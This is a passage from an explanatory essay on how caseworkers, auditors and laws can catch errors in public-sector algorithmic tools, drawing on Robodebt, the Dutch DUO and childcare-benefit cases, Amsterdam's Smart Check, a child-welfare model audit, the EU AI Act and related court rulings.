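income for the year = 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000

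average income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

assumed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

apparent debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The claimant owes nothing because she earned nothing in any fortnight when she claimed. The rule is easy to follow, since it only requires dividing by 26, but her first pay slip, dated January, shows why it fails.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The royal commission's expert, writing for Austaxpolicy, points out that students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. However, in approving a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) describes a group whose debts, when properly recalculated, were at least as large as what the government had taken.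 A reviewer who saw only those files might have concluded that averaging worked.

Staff who looked at the evidence could see the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), she also emailed the head of her department in February 2017 because she feared that others were misleading the head about the scheme. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded. By then the government had also shifted the checking to the people who received the letters, who had to find old pay records to prove they owed nothing.

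Others objected too. In November 2014, before the scheme began, an official in the Department of Social Services called the method "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. In July 2017 a senior tax official asked for an urgent assurance about how the welfare department was using his agency's data, and asked the department to stop using the data until he had one.

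The scheme continued partly because the government was counting on the money. Beach quotes the public inquiry's finding that the package of measures was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the word "averaging" and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Once the scheme was running, a minister used information about benefit recipients in the media, which discouraged criticism. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that the department's head had failed to respond sufficiently to public criticism and some whistle-blower complaints.

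In February 2017 Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, also began a system-level audit of the accuracy of the tax data, but a mistake in the data it received limited the usefulness of its report. The government ended the scheme in November 2019, after unlawfully claiming at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovering about A$751 million. The settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 is worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from an earlier one.

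Taylor found the Robodebt error within months because the rule was readable and she had the right records, so Robodebt is a poor example of an error that a caseworker can't find. But she could not tell from her own files how many other people it affected, and she did not have the power to stop it.

### Three plausible criteria for checking students

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a rule that was just as readable, but the rule's main fault did not appear in any one student's file. DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students, and those who lived close to their parents.

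A Dutch risk profile used students' age, type of course and distance from their parents' home to select whose living arrangements inspectors would check. Each criterion sounds sensible, since a student who claims to live two streets from her parents could easily still be sleeping at home. Staff could compare these details with each student's record, and they reviewed the selection by hand before inspectors visited. The profile did not include family origin, but *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several Dutch failures because it unfairly targeted students from non-European backgrounds. These students were probably more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents.

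People outside the agency noticed the pattern first. Lawyers who represented accused students saw that nearly all their clients had a migration background, and Dutch journalists put these observations together in 2023. The minister then suspended the profile, and the government apologised the following year. DUO had used the profile for more than a decade without measuring this effect. It did not record students' migration background, so the non-profit Algorithm Audit needed figures from the national statistics office to confirm the pattern. Appeals were unlikely to expose it either, because each one depended on whether a particular student lived at a particular address, and a student could win without anyone asking why DUO had selected her.

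An invented example shows why caseworkers can learn so little from the files. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 students with the grant, and the rule flags everyone who lives within five kilometres of their parents. In each group, 30 students really live with their parents.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the grant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Live within 5 km of parents, so flagged | 200 | 100 |
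| Flags with the correct distance | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and living at home | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged and entitled to the grant | 188 | 88 |

A caseworker can check all 300 flags, find that the software measured every distance correctly, and tell an inspector why each student is on the list. But an honest student in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest student in group B (188 of 970, against 88 of 970).

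Keeping a tally would help her only a little. She would see that two thirds of the flagged students belong to group A, but to learn that group A makes up only half of all students with the grant, she would need a count of the students who never reached her desk. The visit results are another clue, because inspectors find misuse in 6% of visits to group A and 12% of visits to group B. But someone who handles 30 cases would expect to see about one confirmed case from each group, which is too few to reveal the difference.

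The difference in flags doesn't show whether the rule is unfair. If students in group A misused the grant twice as often, an agency could argue for checking them more. The table assumes that both groups misuse it equally often, but a real agency would have to check this, and the flagged cases alone aren't enough to do so.

### What a hidden reason kept from Dutch tax officials

The Dutch tax administration's childcare-benefits system is the best-known failure of an opaque risk tool. Buszydlik and colleagues report that its algorithm led to unjustified fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families and drove many of them into poverty or deeper into it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system sent the highest-scoring applications to an official for manual review, but gave the official no information about why they had scored highly. The official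 had to look for problems in a file without knowing what, if anything, had raised suspicion.

One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If the screen had listed the inputs, an official could have seen this in the first case he opened and asked what nationality had to do with childcare costs. Readability makes it easy to spot a group that the rule names, but it does little to reveal a group that the rule reaches through other facts, as at DUO, where age, education and distance stood in for origin.

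Readable inputs would not have solved everything in the childcare case. The tax administration also demanded very large repayments over small paperwork mistakes, and it would have had to end that practice regardless of what caseworkers could see on screen.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid both kinds of failure with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, which the city built to be explainable. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. The model added up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff could see what had raised a score.

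The city also tested the results by group. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though it did not use that information. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the gap shrank.

In 2023 the city ran the adjusted model on real applications. The model was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The Participation Council, which advises the city and includes benefit recipients, had opposed the project all along. Amsterdam stopped the project that November.

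The pilot suggests that audits can catch errors that explanations miss. A caseworker reading the 15 contributions in one woman's file could not have learned that the model was biased against women, because gender was not one of them. The city found the bias by comparing groups, and it repeated the comparison with new applicants instead of relying on the test the model had already passed. The pilot was short, so the size of the new gaps between groups is uncertain. The model also showed no clear improvement over caseworkers, which was arguably reason enough to stop.

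### The cases nobody opens

Staff who examine only flagged cases can find people the tool wrongly flags, but not those it wrongly clears. In the student example, inspectors who visit all 300 flagged students find 24 living at home. That is 8% of visits, compared with the 3% expected from random visits, so the rule looks useful. But the rule fails to flag another 36 students who live at home. It misses 60% of the misuse, and the inspectors can't discover this from the flagged cases alone.

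The agency can estimate how many people it misses only by checking some the rule did not pick. If inspectors visited 500 of the 1,700 unflagged students at random, they would expect to find about 11 living at home, and could scale that up to roughly 36 among all 1,700. This estimate is imprecise and requires 500 visits, nearly all to honest students. For a grant, a short letter asking for proof of address might be enough. In child protection, agencies would find it much harder to justify random investigations, so analysts have to look for missed cases in later hospital or court records, which are also incomplete.

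Selective checking also affects later tools, because agencies often train models on their own past investigations. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, and 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019 started from its recommendations. Buszydlik and colleagues report that the model recommended people from vulnerable groups significantly more often than expected, probably because the training data came from cases that staff had picked. If staff had long looked for problems among single mothers, for example, the data would have contained many more of those problems and little about people whom staff had never thought to check.

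Buszydlik and colleagues used public documents to work out what could go wrong at each stage of the Rotterdam system. Several of the major hazards would have remained with an interpretable model, some because they arise before the model is built. For example, a caseworker could follow every step of the calculation without learning how the city had chosen the people in the training data. The researchers identified these hazards by analysis, not by observing the welfare office, so their study can't show how often each one did harm.

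### What an audit found in a child-welfare model

An audit of a national child-welfare model shows what examining all the results together can reveal. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the model, which is used in an unnamed Latin American country. It scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven official sources. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas and suggests an alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited the model in 2019 and 2020.

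The auditors first examined what the model predicted, which was entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. The government had presented the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability. The developers had tried five possible targets and kept this one because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to a violation of a child's rights. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports them. The tool therefore points caseworkers to children who resemble those who entered the programme in the past.

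The model had a strong AUC of 0.94, which measures how well it ranked children overall, not how well it performed at the threshold that triggers an alert. At that threshold, it caught 73% of the children who were separated and missed the rest.

About 3 in every 1,000 children enter the programme. If the top 5% get an alert, the audit's figures imply roughly these results for 10,000 children:

| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
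|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 478 | 500 |
| No alert | 8 | 9,492 | 9,500 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94. Rarity alone doesn't change an AUC, because the measure compares one separated child with one other child at a time. But a model can easily score well in those comparisons when millions of the other children are plainly at low risk. They are still right to warn that a caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may put aside a worrying report because the child has no alert. In the table, 8 of the 30 children have none.

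They recommend telling every user what the model really predicts, and giving caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. Both changes would be easy. But the detection rate is incomplete by itself, because a tool that flagged every child would detect 100%. Caseworkers should probably also hear that only about 1 alert in 23 is followed by a separation. The other 22 aren't necessarily mistakes, since some of those children may need help without having to leave home.

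The auditors compared groups and found differences that no single case file could have shown. Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others, even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out did not prevent the difference and made it harder to monitor. The model flagged citizen children as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number and so leave few records, and the auditors suspected that the model was failing to flag the children most likely to need help.

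Some of the model's weights were unreliable too. Substance abuse by the mother appeared in only 0.3% of the training records but carried a high weight. A caseworker who could read that weight would probably take the mother's substance abuse as strong evidence of danger, although the records included too few such cases to estimate the weight well. The auditors recommended removing such rare facts from the model and handling them with explicit rules. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents every month, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

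Nobody outside the project can check these findings, because the government and the funder never released the report that Eticas delivered in March 2020. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on the report, and they assume that the system is still running. An audit firm has an interest in showing that audits find problems. Still, a second analyst with the same data could confirm or refute most of these findings in a few days.

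### Who should look for which error

Caseworkers should check for false inputs, misapplied rules and omitted facts, because they have the file and can ask the family. An analyst with 3.9 million rows of data can't see that two reports describe the same bruise. Analysts should check for badly chosen targets, group differences, missed cases and weights based on too few records, because most of the evidence for these errors is in cases that a single caseworker never sees.

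Robodebt's error could be found both in a single case and across many records. Taylor could show that averaging was wrong for one person, and an analyst could then have searched the records for everyone whose job began or ended during the period under review. The same is true of the faulty look-ups in Allegheny County, where screeners saw odd scores one family at a time and apparently nobody connected them.

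To make that connection, an agency needs more than a count of overrides. A caseworker who changes a result could record which input or condition was wrong, what the source showed, and what the result should have been. Suppose staff correct 200 results in a month and give "income earned in only part of the year" as the reason for 90 of them. An analyst can then pick several hundred similar cases at random, including some that nobody questioned, and recalculate them.

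The random sample matters because the 90 reports don't measure how common the error is. Staff report only what they notice, mostly in flagged cases, and a busy office will report less than a quiet one with the same faults. A month without reports could mean that the tool is working or that staff have stopped looking. The reports help analysts decide where to look first, but group differences and missed cases will hardly ever appear in them, so analysts have to test for those on a schedule that doesn't depend on reports.

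Successful appeals are another source of evidence. Each tribunal decision against averaging concerned one person, but together the decisions pointed to a problem with the whole scheme. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended a system for identifying significant decisions and bringing them to the department head's attention. It also called for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, for published business rules that independent experts could examine, and for the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

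Auditors' findings should also reach caseworkers. Once the auditors in Latin America knew that the model's training data included no one aged 16 or 17, caseworkers could have been told in a single line on the screen. They could then have disregarded the score of any 16-year-old without understanding the 280 variables behind it.

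## What power and information must staff have to act on an error?

A caseworker needs permission to set a score aside, whether she reads on her screen that it is unreliable for 16-year-olds or finds an error herself. If the screener in the hotline example spots the double-counted bruise and works out that the family should have 3 points instead of 5, whether the family benefits depends on how her office handles corrections.

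### After the screener finds the mistake

A screener who finds an error may not have the authority to change the default. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes Allegheny County's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion" over screening decisions. A screener who has read both reports may therefore have to persuade a supervisor who hasn't. Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer, had the evidence but no power to act on it. Requiring a supervisor's approval should also stop some mistaken overrides, but it suits disagreements about judgment better than corrections of fact. An agency could let any screener remove a duplicate if she attaches both reports, and require a supervisor's signature only when she accepts the inputs but disagrees with the result.

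Checking also has to fit into the working day. Allegheny's unit makes more than 80 decisions daily. If opening the records behind three conditions takes two minutes per decision, 80 decisions would take 160 minutes, about a third of one person's shift. Reading each family's whole history would occupy 20 people full time if it took two hours per decision. Bristol's worker with the list of 30 names largely gave up checking because it took too long.

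Managers can blame staff both for overriding a tool and for following it. One Douglas County team feared trouble for dismissing a family with a high score. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, and the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers who used it. Green reports that the police chief also blamed the officers, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

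Some sound decisions will turn out badly. If a screener dismisses 40 high-scoring families a year on good grounds, and each still has a 5% chance of a later removal, she should expect two removals. A manager who opens only those two files will think her careless. He would judge her more fairly by what she knew and wrote down when she made each decision.

The correction then has to reach the stored record, the score and the decision. Glenn Rodríguez faced the parole board again with his old score even though an official had accepted the correction. If the screener changes today's score from 5 to 3 but leaves the duplicate report in the database, the software may count both reports again the next time somebody calls about the family. People also give up on a tool if nobody acts on the errors they report, as one dashboard user in Snow's study did.

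The evidence on feedback is mostly indirect. A screener who dismisses a report usually learns nothing further unless somebody calls again. But after the fault in Allegheny's tool, researchers found in the county's records that investigators had opened services far more often for families whose mid-range scores were too low. A monthly list of outcomes might have shown screeners, while the fault was still there, that some low scores deserved suspicion.

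### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who also worked on the interviews with eight judges, doubts that better working conditions would be enough. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

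He objects that people can't do the job these policies give them. They often accept a tool's wrong advice and reject its good advice. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. A promise of human oversight can therefore reassure the public about a tool that the agency should have fixed or rejected. It also shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it. Austria's employment service has praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

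Green also criticises guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. Such guidance gives an agency a reason to want overrides, whether or not they correct errors.

Green's argument is strongest for predictions. Agencies adopt tools because they expect them to predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions. But a screener can check whether the tool counted one bruise twice without having to predict better than it does. He also cites the apartment-price experiments as evidence that transparency makes people worse at catching errors, though the effect did not appear in all of them.

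The Allegheny fault suggests that experienced staff correct some errors. Green concedes this, but replies that algorithmic errors have worsened experts' judgments elsewhere and that training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. That is a good reason not to make staff the main safeguard, but a check that catches only some errors can still be worth having if staff don't also overturn too many correct results. His more lasting criticism concerns tools that would be unjust even if they were accurate. Perfect oversight would make such a tool harder to oppose, because the agency could point to its excellent quality control.

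Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the tool is suitable at all, and show evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He takes as one model a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. How much a tool may do would depend on the decision and on how well the tool has performed in tests:

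| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only people decide, with a tool where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool decides | Mostly or only people decide, with a tool where research shows a benefit |

Hotline decisions require a lot of discretion, so a county would have to show that screeners decide better with the tool than without it. Green wants developers to test this on laypeople first, then on practitioners, and to keep monitoring after launch. The federal grant notice described earlier has no such requirement.

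Green's proposal would be expensive for a small county. The trial of four screens outlined earlier needs at least 168 screeners, and laypeople in an online experiment may do worse than real staff because they have no case files to open. Counties could share the cost by testing one design together. A strict burden of proof would also keep out short, readable checklists that are untested, and leave some agencies relying on inconsistent human judgment in the meantime. Green answers that an agency can reform its work without buying an algorithm.

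### What the EU's AI Act gives to staff

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets special duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III list includes tools for deciding who gets public benefits and some tools for police and courts. The list doesn't name child-protection screening, so a hotline tool would count only if it fits one of the broader entries. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a rule that officials wrote entirely by hand, like Robodebt's averaging, would probably fall outside it, even if it harmed many people.

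Four articles of the law are relevant to whether anyone can check a result. The law calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the agency that uses it the "deployer".

| Article | Main duty | Who gains a means of checking | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider makes the output interpretable and supplies instructions on accuracy and limits | The agency | 2 December 2027 |
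| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | The caseworker, in part | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The agency gives oversight to people with competence, training and authority | The caseworker, in part | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The agency explains the tool's role in a decision to a person who asks | The affected person, in part | 2 August 2026, on paper |

An agency could comply with much of Article 13 by producing a thorough manual, even if its caseworkers never read it. Article 14 applies more directly to their work. The text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system while it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse a result. But the Act doesn't require the screen to show every input and weight, so a score with a short explanation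 and an override button might be enough. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, a 2022 paper on the draft law, criticized the draft for putting little emphasis on what overseers have to do.

Article 26 directly addresses authority, which Taylor lacked. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, summarises it as a duty to appoint people with "competence, training and authority". Article 26 also requires "necessary support", which could include time to open a file, though it sets no minimum. It does not prohibit managers from punishing staff for a sound override.

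Most of these duties haven't started. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties won't apply to a tool already in use by then unless its design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs an opaque score in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to make it comply. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) opposed the delay and said it expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market.

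The amendment also softened a duty to train staff. Agencies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. However, the amendment makes some system-level audits easier by allowing agencies, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check for bias. It doesn't require agencies to run these checks, but it could help one like DUO, which held no data on students' migration background.

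According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person affected has the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and of the main elements of the decision. She might learn that a risk flag led to the review of her claim, but not enough to recompute the flag. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, which the amendment didn't change. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

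### What courts have required

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

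The ruling helps the affected person, who can ask for human intervention and contest the decision even where the law permits automation. A public agency whose staff nearly always follow a score might likewise struggle to argue that one click by an official exempts it from the restriction. But the ruling gives the official no new information, and an agency's easiest response may be to ask for more overrides.

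In 2025 the same court ruled on how much the affected person must be told. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the check used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to show her how different data would have changed the result.

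For the invented hotline rule, the agency could tell a parent, "We counted two reports. With one, you would have scored 3." The parent may know that both calls concerned one bruise, and so could use this statement to check the score. Caseworkers benefit only indirectly, if the agency shows them the same text. Some American judges mistook such statements for new facts about the defendant, which suggests that the wording needs testing.

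Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold the disputed information simply by calling its method a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Eric Loomis did less well in Wisconsin, where he challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen COMPAS scores and the maker kept the calculation secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and criminal history behind the scores. But, as Rodríguez found, checking them doesn't show how much one false answer affects the scores. The court also ordered that a list of cautions accompany future scores, but this gave nobody a way to check the calculation. A judge who reads the cautions knows that the tool may be wrong but can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular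 defendant.

Green finds the court's reasoning circular. The court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, yet it upheld this sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without them. If scores are not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to look at them.

### Would published criteria help people cheat?

Protecting a benefit system is a better argument for secrecy than protecting a vendor's trade secret. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model to select claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system, and that its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said the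 department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. It also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A reviewer can correct a payment but can't undo the stress that a review causes somebody whose claim was right.

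UK law may not help that person much. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the strongest rights against automated decisions apply when no human is meaningfully involved in a significant decision. The department can reply that the model only chooses whom to review and that an official decides about the money.

The danger of evasion depends on which facts the model uses. If the department announced that it checks claims with savings just below the legal limit, a dishonest claimant could declare a lower figure, but he couldn't easily change his age or the wages his employer reports to the tax office. A short rule is also easier to evade than a model with hundreds of inputs, which is a drawback of readability.

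Even so, many payment errors are honest mistakes. Suppose 210 of 1,000 reviewed claims contain an error, and 60 of those errors are deliberate. The 21% error rate is real, but the other figures here are hypothetical. If publishing the model's criteria let half of the deliberate errors escape detection, the department would miss 30 errors. If it also led a fifth of the 150 claimants who made honest mistakes to correct their own claims, it would prevent 30. The department might still lose money, because deliberate errors may be larger. But it could measure these effects by publishing one criterion and tracking the results, and random reviews would still catch some people who had learned to avoid the model.

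Evasion is a minor concern with New York City's child-protection model. A critical feature in Defector, which relies partly on an investigation by The Markup, reports that the city's children's agency has used the model since 2018 and now has six such tools. The original was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. It uses 279 variables, including the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. Parents can't change most of these facts to escape attention.

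The agency argues that the public needn't oversee the tools because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. This is close to what Green warns about, because a promise that humans decide replaces scrutiny of the tool. The city's yearly disclosures don't detail the training data or exactly how caseworkers use the results. One input counts a family's earlier contact with the agency even if investigators found no abuse or neglect. A caseworker who could see that might give less weight to a score based on three unfounded reports.

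An agency can show criteria to its staff without publishing them. The British department's argument does not require it to hide from a reviewer why the model picked a claim. If her screen showed that the rent on the claim differs from the landlord's figure, she could check the rent first. The department could restrict access to the full list of criteria and log who opens it. It could also give everything to an outside auditor, much as the EU court requires when a company claims trade secrecy.

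Under this compromise, staff can leak criteria or, as Allegheny's administrators feared, adjust the inputs. A reviewer who knows that the model chose a claim because of its rent may check only the rent and miss an error in the savings. The department could put some randomly chosen claims in her queue without telling her which they are. Her findings would show whether the model picks out errors better than chance, but she would have to record her own first view before seeing the model's reasons.

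A claimant can't check information she can't see, so the department could send her every fact it holds about her claim, including those the model ignores. She could then point out that her rent is £750, not £900, without learning whether the model uses rent.
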